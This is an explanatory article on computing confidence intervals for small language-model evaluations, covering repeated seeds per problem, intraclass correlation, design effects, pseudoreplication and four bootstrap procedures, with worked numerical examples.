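# Confidence intervals for small language-model evaluations: resampling problems or seeds, and what zero counts and perfect scores show

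## What does a small evaluation measure when each problem is run several times?

An evaluation of a language model is a set of problems and a rule for grading the model's answers. Developers usually report one percentage, the share of answers marked correct. That percentage is an estimate, because other problems of the same kind would have given a different figure. A second run on the same problems might too, since a language model does not always answer the same question in the same way. A confidence interval is a range around the estimate that expresses this uncertainty. The common methods of computing one agree closely when there are thousands of independent problems, but they can disagree a good deal when there are only a few dozen. Running each problem several times makes it harder to choose a method, because it adds answers without adding problems.

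### Why evaluations stay small

Large benchmarks are easy to find. The mathematics benchmark MATH, for example, has 5,000 problems in the tables of *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), a guide to the statistics of model evaluations. But *Position* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) points out that large benchmarks tend to hold fairly simple tasks that many models have already mastered. Tests of advanced ability are expensive because specialists must write and check each item. The paper's example is CUAD, a set of 510 annotated contracts with an estimated cost of about $2 million.

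The hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level mathematics problems, has only 43 problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that the institute repaired 12 problems in this tier and removed 7 in June 2026. Two of the remaining problems are public, and Epoch's scores normally cover only the private ones, so a score is normally based on 41 problems. A typical FrontierMath problem takes a researcher in the relevant branch several hours to solve, and the hardest take days, so it would be difficult to enlarge the set quickly.

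The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a competition for school students that developers also use to test language models. Each exam has 15 problems. The organisers set two exams in 2025, so an evaluation that uses both has 30 problems.

Even a large suite can have few tasks in the range being measured. METR, a non-profit organisation, estimates how long a task an AI agent can complete, measuring length by the time a human expert needs. In January 2026 it enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). Only five of the 228 were 16 hours or longer, The Decoder reported, and METR called its measurements in that range unstable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November 2026 update, adds tasks far longer than those in the original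 suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), so the figure of five describes the earlier suite.

Rerunning an existing problem takes much less work than creating a new one, so evaluators run each problem several times. METR's standard procedure is six independent runs per task, or roughly a thousand per model, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

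### The table of results

The data from such an evaluation form a table. Each row is a problem, meaning one task or question, and there are m of them. Each column is a seed, meaning one repeated run of the same model on the same problem, with nothing changed except the random draws made along the way. There are k seeds per problem. The entry x_ij is 1 if the model solved problem i on run j and 0 if it did not. An invented table with m = 5 and k = 4 looks like this:

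| Problem | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Seed 4 | Problem score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 |

The mean score is the sum of all the entries divided by m × k, here 12/20 = 0.60. Averaging the five problem scores gives the same number, as long as every problem has the same number of runs. If some runs crash and nobody replaces them, the two averages can differ. For example, if a model solves one of two problems on all six runs and fails the other on the only two runs that finished, the pooled average is 6/8, or 75 percent, while the average of the problem scores is 50 percent.

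Each problem i has an unobserved success rate p_i, the probability that the model solves it on a single run. The problem score estimates p_i, but only crudely with four seeds. A model with p_i = 0.9 succeeds on all four runs about 66 percent of the time (0.9⁴), so the score of 1.00 for problem A is compatible with a model that sometimes fails it. Miller expresses the same idea by writing a score as s_i = x_i + ε_i, where x_i is the model's average score on the question (here p_i) and ε_i is a random deviation that averages zero.

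Success rates can differ greatly between problems, even when the problems take humans a similar amount of time. METR found that, on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A mean score near one half can therefore describe a model that is unpredictable on every problem, or one that always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest. Because success rates vary between problems, several seeds on one problem are not independent evidence about other problems.

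### Why the same model gives different answers

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. A single different token early in a long solution can lead to a different final answer. The word "seed" comes from the number that starts a computer's random-number generator. In machine learning it can also mean a separate training run, which produces a different model rather than another answer from the same model.

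The sampling temperature controls how random the choice of tokens is. A lower temperature makes the most likely tokens more likely to be chosen. Runs at temperature zero often differ, even though the software always takes the most likely token and should produce the same output each time. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, trace this remaining variation to rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of an addition can change its result. With three significant digits, (1000 + 4) + 4 gives 1000, because each 4 is rounded away, while 1000 + (4 + 4) gives 1010. The hardware, the software framework and the other requests in the same batch can all alter the order of the arithmetic, and occasionally this changes which token is chosen. For models that reason at length before answering, Kübler and colleagues cite earlier work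 that found accuracy differences of up to 9 percent between set-ups that should in theory have been equivalent.

Temperature also affects what an evaluation measures. Miller gives the example of a true-or-false test on which a model's success rates, at temperature one, are spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, with an average of 2/3. At temperature zero the model always gives its likelier answer, so each rate above one half becomes 1, each rate below it becomes 0, and the average rises to 3/4. The per-problem success rate therefore depends on the model's settings, and an evaluator who lowers the temperature to get steadier results may end up measuring a different quantity.

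### Standard error, confidence interval and coverage

Imagine repeating a whole evaluation many times and writing down the mean score each time. The standard deviation of those mean scores is the standard error. For n independent answers, each correct with probability p, it is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n),

because a single answer has variance p(1 − p) and averaging n independent answers divides the variance by n. Evaluators do not know p, so they put the observed score in its place. For scores that can take fractional values, such as the problem scores in the table, Miller estimates the variance from the spread of the scores themselves: sum the squared distances from the mean, divide by one less than the number of scores, divide again by the number of scores, and take the square root. For 1.00, 1.00, 0.75, 0.25 and 0.00 the squared distances from 0.60 add up to 0.825, and the standard error is √(0.825/4/5),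 or about 0.20.

A 95% confidence interval is commonly the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. The factor 1.96 comes from the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent quantities has an approximately normal, bell-shaped distribution. Suppose a model runs once on each problem and solves about half of them. The interval extends 1.4 percentage points on either side of the score with 5,000 problems, 15 points with 43 problems, and 18 points with 30. For the five problem scores above, the same formula gives an interval from 0.20 to just under 1.00. That interval is almost uninformative, and five problems are too few to rely on the central limit theorem.

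The 95 percent describes the method rather than any single interval. If an evaluator repeated the experiment many times, a sound method would produce intervals that contain the true value in 95 percent of the repetitions. The share that actually contain it is the method's coverage. Statisticians cannot measure coverage in real experiments, where the true value is unknown, so they use simulation. They choose a true success rate, generate artificial results from it, build an interval from each set of results and count how many intervals contain that rate. Bowyer and colleagues did this for evaluations of several sizes, with independent problems and one answer to each. At 100 problems, intervals of plus or minus 1.96 standard errors had a coverage of 92.5 percent, so an evaluator who reports them as 95 percent intervals claims somewhat more certainty than the data support.

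### The bootstrap, by hand

The bootstrap produces a confidence interval without assuming a bell-shaped distribution. Collecting many fresh samples from the source of the data would show how much their averages vary. The bootstrap approximates this by drawing new samples from the sample already collected.

Take the five problem scores again: 1.00, 1.00, 0.75, 0.25 and 0.00. Write each on a slip of paper and put the slips in a bag. Draw one, note the number, put it back, and repeat until there are five numbers. Returning the slip is essential, since five draws without replacement would always give the same five numbers and the same average. Three rounds might go as follows:

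- B, B, E, C, A: the scores 1.00, 1.00, 0.00, 0.75 and 1.00 average 0.75.
- D, E, A, D, C: the scores 0.25, 0.00, 1.00, 0.25 and 0.75 average 0.45.
- E, C, E, B, D: the scores 0.00, 0.75, 0.00, 1.00 and 0.25 average 0.40.

A computer does this thousands of times (10,000 in the experiments of Bowyer and colleagues), sorts the averages, and drops the lowest 2.5 percent and the highest 2.5 percent. The remaining averages span the 95% bootstrap interval.

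With five slips, we can count every case instead of simulating. There are 5⁵ = 3,125 equally likely sequences of draws, and 2.5 percent of that is about 78. Sixty-six sequences average below 0.25 and another 71 average exactly 0.25, so the interval's lower limit is 0.25. At the top, 32 sequences contain only draws of A and B and average 1.00, and another 80 average 0.95, so the upper limit is 0.95. This interval is a little narrower than the one from the formula and, unlike that one, can never extend beyond the range of possible scores.

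Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a plain average over many questions, where the formula works just as well, and would keep it for complicated sampling schemes or statistics. The bootstrap does make the choice of what to write on the slips explicit. The example used five problem scores, but the same table also contains twenty single answers, and a bag with twenty slips would give a different interval.

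### These problems or new problems

Every confidence interval is for a particular quantity, and a mean score of 0.60 can estimate two different quantities.

The fixed-set target is the model's average success rate on exactly the problems in the evaluation, (p_1 + … + p_m)/m. For example, a hospital that uses 12 standard report forms might test a model several times on each one to estimate how often it fills them in correctly. The hospital uses no other forms, so the only uncertainty comes from the limited number of runs, and with enough runs it could make the estimate as precise as it liked.

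The new-problem target is the model's average success rate over the population from which the problems are assumed to be drawn. Someone who runs a model on the 30 AIME problems of 2025 to find out how good it is at competition mathematics wants to estimate this rate, because the answer should also apply to next year's problems. Miller calls the population a super-population and describes it as hypothetical, infinite and unseen. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), which summarizes Miller's paper for a wider audience, calls it a "question universe". The random draw is also an assumption, which Kübler and colleagues adopt for their own analysis while noting that the examples in a benchmark may be hand-picked. Even unlimited seeds would not determine the new-problem target, because they give no information about problems that the evaluation left out.

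Suppose the true success rates on problems A to E in the five-problem table are 0.95, 0.90, 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05. The fixed-set target is then 0.57, and the mean score of 0.60 is 0.03 too high because of luck in the runs. Suppose also that the five problems are easier than most, and that the average success rate over all problems of this kind is 0.45. The same score is then 0.15 above the new-problem target. An interval from 0.50 to 0.70 would contain the fixed-set target but not the new-problem target.

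Coverage also depends on the target, because repeating the experiment means something different for each one. For the fixed-set target, it means running A to E again with new seeds, while for the new-problem target it means drawing five other problems and running those. A method can reach 95 percent coverage for the fixed-set target and fall well short for the new-problem target. Evaluators disagree about which target a published interval should be for.

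## Why are several seeds on one problem not independent evidence?

All the seeds on one problem share the same success rate p_i, so their results are correlated when the problem is itself a random draw. Once the problem is given, the seeds are independent, because each run makes fresh random draws and its result has no effect on the next run. An evaluator who knew p_i would therefore learn nothing about run 2 from the result of run 1, but one who does not know it learns something, because a success on run 1 suggests that the model tends to solve this problem.

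Suppose a model always solves half of the problems in a population and never solves the other half. An evaluator draws one problem at random and runs the model on it twice. Each run, considered alone, has a 1/2 chance of success. If the runs were independent, both would succeed with probability 1/4. The actual probability is 1/2, because both runs always have the same result. The first run shows which kind of problem was drawn, so another 99 runs on it would add no information about the model's success rate across the population.

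Suppose the evaluator draws two problems, gets one of each kind, and runs each 100 times. The result is 100 correct answers out of 200. If these runs were like 200 tosses of a fair coin, repeating the evaluation would give a score between 40 and 60 percent more than 99 times in 100. But a second evaluator who draws two new problems has a 1/4 chance of getting two that the model always solves and a 1/4 chance of getting two that it never solves. Half of all such evaluations would therefore score 0 or 100 percent, however many seeds they used.

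The same effect occurs, but is weaker, when the rates are less extreme. If half of the problems have p_i = 0.9 and the other half have p_i = 0.1, the chance of success before any run is 0.5. After one success, the probability that the problem has p_i = 0.9 is 0.9, so the next run succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

### Splitting the variance of the mean score

Write μ for the new-problem target, the population average of p_i. A single answer can differ from μ because the problem is easier or harder than average, and because the run went well or badly for that problem:

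x_ij − μ = (p_i − μ) + (x_ij − p_i).

Let τ² be the variance of p_i between problems, and let σ² be the average of p_i(1 − p_i), the variance between runs on the same problem. The error in the mean score is the sum of the between-problem and between-run deviations, each averaged over the whole table.

The run part, x_ij − p_i, takes a new value in each of the m × k cells, so averaging divides its variance by mk. The problem part, p_i − μ, has the same value in all k cells of a row. The table contains only m independent values of it, and averaging divides its variance by m. The two parts are uncorrelated, because on any given problem the run part averages zero. Their variances therefore add:

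Var(mean score) = τ²/m + σ²/(mk).

Extra seeds shrink only the σ² term. Miller derives the same split from the law of total variance and notes that evaluators cannot reduce the variance between questions, because it is a property of the population. Drawing more problems reduces both terms.

When answers are either right or wrong, the two variances always add up to μ(1 − μ), the variance of a single answer. In the population with rates of 0.9 and 0.1, τ² is 0.4² = 0.16 and σ² is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, for a total of 0.25. In the all-or-nothing population, τ² is 0.25 and σ² is zero. Both populations have a mean of one half and the same single-answer variance, but repeated seeds make the estimate more precise only when σ² is above zero.

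The problems do not vary for the fixed-set target, so the τ² term disappears. Only the variation between runs remains, and the seeds are independent evidence for that target.

### From the ICC to an effective sample size

The intraclass correlation, or ICC, is the share of the single-answer variance that comes from differences between problems:

ICC = τ²/(τ² + σ²).

The ICC is also the correlation between two seeds on the same problem. Their run parts are independent, so their covariance comes entirely from the shared term p_i − μ and equals τ². Dividing by the single-answer variance, τ² + σ², gives the ICC, which is 0.64 in the population with rates of 0.9 and 0.1.

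If all m × k answers were independent, the variance of the mean score would be (τ² + σ²)/(mk). The design effect is the actual variance divided by this figure:

(τ²/m + σ²/(mk)) ÷ ((τ² + σ²)/(mk)) = (kτ² + σ²)/(τ² + σ²) = 1 + (k − 1) × ICC.

The last step uses the fact that τ² makes up a share ICC of the total and σ² the remaining 1 − ICC. Dividing the number of answers by the design effect gives the effective sample size:

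effective sample size = mk/(1 + (k − 1) × ICC).

If the ICC is 0, every problem has the same success rate, the design effect is 1, and the effective sample size is mk, the full number of answers. If the ICC is 1, the model either always or never solves each problem, the design effect is k, and the effective sample size is m. Between these extremes, the effective sample size rises with k but never exceeds m/ICC. With 30 problems and an ICC of 0.6, ten seeds per problem give 300 answers but an effective sample size of about 47, and more seeds could not raise it above 50.

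The formula comes from survey research. Leslie Kish introduced the term "design effect" in his 1965 book *Survey Sampling* for the ratio between an estimate's variance under a complicated sampling plan and its variance under simple random sampling. Pollsters often interview several people in the same household or neighbourhood to save travel. Neighbours tend to resemble each other, so these interviews provide less information than the same number with people chosen independently. With a design effect of 2, 1,000 interviews are only as informative as 500 independent ones. In a model evaluation, each problem corresponds to a household and its seeds correspond to the household's members.

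An evaluator can estimate the ICC from the results by correcting for luck in the problem scores. Luck makes the scores vary more than the underlying success rates do, so the variance of the scores is τ² + σ²/k rather than τ². In the five-problem table, that variance is 0.825/4, or about 0.206. The sample variance of the four answers is 0.25 on problems C and D, which had mixed results, and zero on the other three. The average, 0.10, estimates σ². Subtracting 0.10/4 from 0.206 leaves about 0.181 for τ². The ICC is then 0.181/0.281, or about 0.64, and the design effect is about 2.9, so the twenty answers give about as much information as seven independent ones. With only five problems, these are very rough estimates.

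### What goes wrong when the answers are pooled

Putting all m × k answers into the standard-error formula for independent answers, with n = mk, gives a standard error that is too small. Miller warns that this pooled standard error is inconsistent, meaning it does not converge to the right value as the data grow. With k fixed, adding problems shrinks the pooled and true standard errors at the same rate, so the pooled one stays too small by a factor of the square root of the design effect. Adding seeds makes the discrepancy worse, because the pooled standard error falls towards zero while the true one cannot fall below τ/√m.

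Miller recommends averaging the scores across seeds on each problem first, then computing the standard error from the m problem averages. These averages are independent if the problems are. Each has variance τ² + σ²/k, so the variance of the overall mean is (τ² + σ²/k)/m. The evaluator therefore gets the right standard error without estimating the ICC.

For questions that come in groups, such as several questions about one text, Miller uses a clustered standard error. It adds a term to the ordinary variance for every pair of scores in the same group, equal to the product of their deviations from the overall mean. These products roughly cancel if scores within a group are unrelated, while each group counts as one observation if its scores are identical. Treating the seeds on one problem as a group gives almost the same standard error as using problem scores. On the five-problem table it gives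 0.18 instead of 0.20, and the difference shrinks as the number of problems grows.

The correction can be large. MGSM is a set of 250 school mathematics questions, each in ten languages, and Miller found that its clustered standard error was 1.88 times the ordinary one. Squaring that ratio gives a design effect of about 3.5, which implies an ICC of about 0.28 with ten versions of each question. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, the ratio was 3.05. Different seeds on one problem usually give even more similar results than translations of one question, because the prompt does not change.

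Kübler and colleagues argue against pooling with a thought experiment about copies. To test whether a compressed version of a model is worse than the original, they look only at problems on which the two versions disagree. If compression did no harm, each disagreement would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. Suppose the versions disagree on four problems and the original does better on three. A fair coin gives three or more heads in four tosses with probability 5/16, so the p-value (the probability of a result at least this favorable to the original if compression did no harm) is 0.31, which is no evidence of damage.

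Now suppose the evaluator runs everything ten times at a temperature so low that every rerun gives identical results. The pooled count is 30 wins in 40 disagreements, and the p-value falls to about 0.001. The reruns add no information, yet they make an unremarkable result highly significant, and more reruns would push the p-value arbitrarily close to zero. Averaging the runs on each problem prevents this, because there are still only four problems with a difference, three in one direction and one in the other. Kübler and colleagues then test the averages by randomly flipping the sign of each problem's difference. In this example, the test gives a p-value of 5/16 for any number of reruns.

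Identical copies correspond to an ICC of 1. Real reruns usually differ a little and add some information, so pooling them exaggerates the evidence less than pooling identical copies would. Repeated runs are common. Kübler and colleagues mention that, as of autumn 2025, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite ranking of models, ran the 30 problems of AIME 2025 ten times each. This gives 300 answers, as many as a medium-sized benchmark, from only 30 problems.

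### The same mistake in ecology

Ecologists call this error pseudoreplication, a term from Hurlbert's *Pseudoreplication and the Design of Ecological Field Experiments* (1984). In one of his examples, a researcher studies how fast maple leaves decompose on a lake bed by filling eight net bags with leaves, placing them all at one spot one metre deep, and weighing what remains after a month. The average describes that spot well, but the researcher can't tell from the eight bags how the rate varies from place to place at the same depth.

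The researcher then puts eight more bags at one spot ten metres down and finds a statistically significant difference. This is good evidence that the two spots differ, but not that the two depths do, because two spots at the same depth might have differed just as much. In Hurlbert's terms, the experimental units are the locations, and the bags are more like measuring instruments. Similarly, a problem corresponds to a location, and each seed to another bag at that location.

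Hurlbert checked 176 experimental studies published since 1960 and found pseudoreplication in 27 percent of them, or 48 percent of those that used statistical tests. He saw the error as combining a sampling plan with an analysis that does not fit the hypothesis, and did not object to placing many bags at one spot. Similarly, an evaluator can run a problem 100 times, as long as they do not use the spread between runs to measure uncertainty about other problems.

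In a later commentary, *Dragging Statistical Malpractice into the Sunshine*, Hurlbert (1993) lists simple, temporal and sacrificial pseudoreplication as three of the most common errors. Pooling seeds most closely matches the sacrificial kind, in which a researcher has several genuine replicates but pools their samples before the analysis, and so sacrifices the information about how much the replicates differ. An evaluation with 30 problems contains evidence about variation between problems, but a standard error computed from the pooled seeds leaves it out.

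### How large the ICC is in practice

How much this matters depends on how similar the results are across seeds. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* for AI agents, which are models that work through several steps and can use tools. Their main benchmark was GAIA, which groups questions into three levels by the number of steps and tools they need. They ran GPT-4o and GPT-5, both with web search, 64 times on every question. They also ran eight model set-ups 64 times on 50 questions from FRAMES, which tests whether a model can find and combine facts from several documents. The last column below applies the effective-sample-size formula to their figures.

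| Benchmark and model | Problems | Answers | ICC | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA Level 1, GPT-4o | 53 | 3,392 | 0.561 | 93 |
| GAIA Level 1, GPT-5 | 53 | 3,392 | 0.774 | 68 |
| GAIA Level 2, GPT-4o | 86 | 5,504 | 0.662 | 129 |
| GAIA Level 2, GPT-5 | 86 | 5,504 | 0.745 | 115 |
| GAIA Level 3, GPT-4o | 26 | 1,664 | 0.304 | 83 |
| GAIA Level 3, GPT-5 | 26 | 1,664 | 0.629 | 41 |
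| FRAMES, GPT-5 with search (lowest ICC) | 50 | 3,200 | 0.496 | 99 |
| FRAMES, GPT-4o with search (highest ICC) | 50 | 3,200 | 0.735 | 68 |

Thousands of answers have an effective sample size of between 41 and 129, which in most rows is less than twice the number of problems. On a separate sample of 50 GAIA questions, seven models had ICCs between 0.67 and 0.77.

If success rates were spread evenly from 0 to 1, τ² would be 1/12 and σ² would be 1/6, as Miller calculates, and the ICC would be only 1/3. An ICC of 0.7 requires many problems that a model nearly always solves or nearly always fails. Kübler and colleagues found such a pattern on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. They ran the small model Llama-3.1 8B Instruct ten times on each of 12,032 questions, and nearly half gave the same result all ten times. With evenly spread success rates, about 18 percent would.

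The formula for τ² printed by Mustahsan and colleagues is the plain variance of the problem scores, without the correction for luck, so it gives ICCs that are too high when there are few trials (their word for seeds). This fits their own results for GPT-4o on Level 3, where the estimate fell from 0.428 with two trials to 0.304 with 64. The remaining error at 64 trials is tiny. They ran o4-mini deep research, a slower research agent, only eight times per question and reported ICCs of 0.664 on FRAMES and 0.621 on GAIA, which the correction would lower to about 0.65 and 0.60. The variation between their trials also comes from search services and timeouts, not just the model's own random sampling.

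The paper also gives the pooled standard error that Miller warns against. But the intervals in its results tables evidently come from the problem scores, because the GPT-4o interval on Level 1 is about six times as wide as the pooled formula would give.

Mustahsan and colleagues use the ICC mainly to measure an agent's consistency. They call values of at least 0.75 good, values from 0.50 to 0.75 moderate and lower values poor. A high ICC means that one run on a problem predicts the next run on it well. It also means that extra seeds on the same problem add little to an estimate of performance on new problems, because they mostly repeat the earlier results.

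A low ICC is harder to interpret, because it can come from erratic runs or from problems that are all about equally hard for the model. On Level 3, Mustahsan and colleagues report more run-to-run variance for GPT-5 (σ² of about 0.09) than for GPT-4o (about 0.04). They nevertheless interpret the rise in ICC, from 0.304 for GPT-4o to 0.629 for GPT-5, as a large gain in consistency. GPT-4o solved only 6.6 percent of these problems. It failed nearly all of them nearly every time, so its results varied little between runs or between problems. Its ICC was low because the variance between problems was especially small. Reporting σ² alongside the ICC would make this visible.

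An ICC also depends on what the groups are. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) ran 432 configurations of an agent five times each on four scientific tasks, varying the instructions, the time limit and the underlying model, among other things. Among runs in which the agent made a genuine attempt, about 54 percent of the variance in scores came from repeating the same configuration, and 46 percent came from differences between configurations. The 46 percent is a between-group share, as an ICC is, but the groups are configurations. The design effect for a set of problems needs a correlation between runs on the same problem, which the study did not measure.

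## How much wider is the interval when problems are resampled instead of seeds?

Resampling whole problems instead of single answers multiplies the width of a confidence interval by about √(1 + (k − 1) × ICC), the square root of the design effect. The table gives this factor for different numbers of seeds.

| Seeds per problem | ICC 0 | ICC 0.1 | ICC 0.3 | ICC 0.5 | ICC 0.7 | ICC 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
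| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 3.2 |
| 20 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 2.6 | 3.2 | 3.8 | 4.5 |

With 20 seeds and an ICC of 0.7, which is typical of the agents that Mustahsan and colleagues tested on GAIA, the interval becomes nearly four times as wide.

The factor compares resampling problems with resampling all the answers from one pool. An evaluator can also resample seeds within each problem, which usually gives an even narrower interval, or resample problems and seeds together.

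### Four ways to resample one table

Each of the four procedures starts from the table of m × k answers and produces a new table of the same size. The evaluator repeats the procedure thousands of times, and the standard deviation of the resulting mean scores is the bootstrap standard error. τ² is the variance between problems, and σ² is the average variance between runs on one problem.

The seed-level bootstrap ignores which problem each answer came from:

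1. Put all m × k answers into one bag.
2. Draw m × k answers at random, returning each one before the next draw.
3. Average the drawn answers.

It estimates a variance of (τ² + σ²)/(mk).

The within-problem bootstrap keeps every problem:

1. For each problem, put its k answers into a separate bag.
2. Draw k answers with replacement from each bag.
3. Average all the drawn answers.

It estimates a variance of σ²/(mk).

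The problem-clustered bootstrap keeps the answers to a problem together:

1. Draw m problems at random with replacement.
2. Take all k answers to each drawn problem, and take them twice if the problem came up twice.
3. Average all these answers.

It estimates a variance of τ²/m + σ²/(mk).

The two-stage bootstrap draws at both levels:

1. Draw m problems at random with replacement.
2. For each drawn problem, draw k answers with replacement from its own k answers.
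3. Average all the drawn answers.

It estimates a variance of about τ²/m + 2σ²/(mk).

The variance for the problem-clustered bootstrap includes σ², even though this bootstrap never redraws a seed, because the observed problem scores already contain random variation from the runs. Redrawing the seeds as well adds that variation a second time, so the two-stage variance has 2σ² where the others have σ².

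These expressions are approximations. A bootstrap uses the observed scores in place of the population, so the variance between problems comes out too small by a factor of (m − 1)/m, and the variance between runs by a factor of (k − 1)/k. The shortfall from having few problems is usually more serious.

### Ten problems with twenty seeds each

Suppose an evaluator runs a model 20 times on each of 10 problems, with these results:

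| Problem | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successes | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 18 | 12 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 120 |
| Problem score | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 6.0 |
| Squared distance from 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 1.70 |
| Score × (1 − score) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.70 |

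The mean score is 120/200 = 0.60. Dividing the last two sums by 10 gives 0.17 for the variance of the problem scores and 0.07 for the average variance within a problem. They add up to the variance of a single answer, 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. These three variances are enough to calculate all four bootstrap standard errors by hand. The half-widths below are 1.96 standard errors.

| Procedure | Variance of the mean | Standard error | Half-width | Approximate 95% interval |
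|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within-problem | 0.07/200 = 0.00035 | 0.019 | 0.04 | 0.56 to 0.64 |
| Seed-level | 0.24/200 = 0.00120 | 0.035 | 0.07 | 0.53 to 0.67 |
| Problem-clustered | 0.17/10 = 0.01700 | 0.130 | 0.26 | 0.34 to 0.86 |
| Two-stage | 0.01700 + 0.00035 = 0.01735 | 0.132 | 0.26 | 0.34 to 0.86 |

The same 200 answers support an interval of 8 percentage points or one of more than 50, depending on what the evaluator resamples.

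The interval is wider when problems are resampled because the mean can vary much more from round to round. In a within-problem round, problems A to D always score 1 and problems I and J always score 0, because each has twenty identical answers to draw from. Only E, F, G and H can change. If they get 17, 13, 5 and 4 successes, the mean is 119/200, or 0.595. If a problem-clustered round draws A twice, C, E, F and G once each, and I and J twice each, the mean is 0.48. If it draws A, C, E, F, H and I once each and B and D twice each, the mean is 0.77.

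The ICC estimate uses the same corrections as the five-problem table. The variance of the problem scores is 1.70/9 = 0.189, and σ² is 0.07 × 20/19 = 0.074. τ² is then 0.189 − 0.074/20, or about 0.185, and the ICC is 0.185/(0.185 + 0.074), or about 0.715. The design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.715 = 14.6, and the effective sample size is 200/14.6, or about 14.

The square root of 14.6 is 3.8, close to the ratio of the problem-clustered standard error to the seed-level one in the table, which is 3.76 before rounding. The small difference comes from the corrections.

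### Why the seed-level interval fits neither target

The seed-level interval is too wide for the fixed-set target and too narrow for the new-problem target. Its variance of 0.0012 is the sum of 0.07/200 = 0.00035 from randomness in the runs and 0.17/200 = 0.00085 from differences between problems.

For the fixed-set target, the second part should not be included. Repeating the evaluation on the same ten problems would again give each problem exactly 20 runs. In a seed-level resample, the number of answers from problem A varies around an average of 20, with a standard deviation of about 4. Some resamples therefore contain too many answers from easy problems and others too many from hard ones, which adds variation that could not occur in a real repetition.

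For the new-problem target, the second part belongs in the calculation, but it should be 0.17/10, twenty times as large. A new evaluation would replace whole problems. A problem-clustered resample omits problem A about 35 percent of the time (0.9¹⁰), and all 20 of its successes disappear with it. A seed-level resample omits all 20 with a probability of less than one in a billion (0.9²⁰⁰), so the seed-level bootstrap almost never produces a sample that resembles an evaluation with different problems.

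If the true variances match the corrected estimates and mean scores are roughly normal, the seed-level interval of plus or minus 0.07 would contain the fixed-set target more than 99.9 percent of the time, but the new-problem target only about 38 percent of the time. The within-problem interval would have about the right coverage for the fixed-set target, but would contain the new-problem target only about a fifth of the time.

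Correcting a pooled interval requires the results for each problem, or at least the intraclass correlation (ICC). An evaluator who has only the interval can't correct it by choosing a different target.

### When all problems are equally hard

The methods give nearly the same interval if the model has the same success rate on every problem. Suppose the true rate is 0.6 on all ten, and by chance the model gets 16, 14, 13, 13, 12, 12, 11, 11, 10 and 8 successes. The mean is again 0.60, but the squared distances of the problem scores from the mean add to only 0.11, and the variances within problems add to 2.29.

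The seed-level standard error is still 0.035, because it depends only on the total number of successes. The within-problem standard error rises to √(0.229/200), or 0.034, and the problem-clustered one falls to √(0.011/10), or 0.033. The estimated ICC is almost exactly zero, so the 200 answers give about as much information as 200 independent ones. The two targets are also the same, since a model with the same success rate on every problem has the same average on these ten as on any others.

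The two-stage bootstrap gives a standard error of 0.047, about 40 percent larger than the others, because its variance is the sum of the within-problem and problem-clustered variances. This sum counts luck twice, which had no visible effect in the original example because differences between problems made up nearly all of the variance. Here luck is the only source of variance, so the interval is clearly too wide.

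Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, found a similar effect in simulations of text classification. The simulations modeled a study that collects several texts from each person, so a person corresponds to a problem and a text to a seed. The simulated classifier was right 90 percent of the time on average, with an ICC of about 0.1. Anglin compared the problem-clustered and two-stage procedures, which the paper calls the "cluster bootstrap" and "hierarchical bootstrap". To stabilize both, Anglin added an artificial person with one correct and one incorrect answer.

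When each person contributed about three texts, the two-stage intervals consistently had coverage above 95 percent. With about 30 texts from each of 20 people, coverage was 94.7 percent for the two-stage intervals and 91.7 percent for the cluster intervals. The extra variance from the second draw probably offset the loss of coverage that comes from having only 20 people. This offset is coincidental, and its size depends on the number of seeds and the ICC, so it is not a dependable correction for having few problems.

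### The clustered standard error as a formula

The clustered standard error gives almost the same answer as the problem-clustered bootstrap, without any resampling. Miller writes it as

SE²(clustered) = SE²(ordinary) + (1/n²) × Σ (x − x̄)(x′ − x̄),

where n is the number of answers, x̄ is the mean score, and the sum runs over every ordered pair of different answers x and x′ in the same group. In the worked example, n is 200 and each problem is a group.

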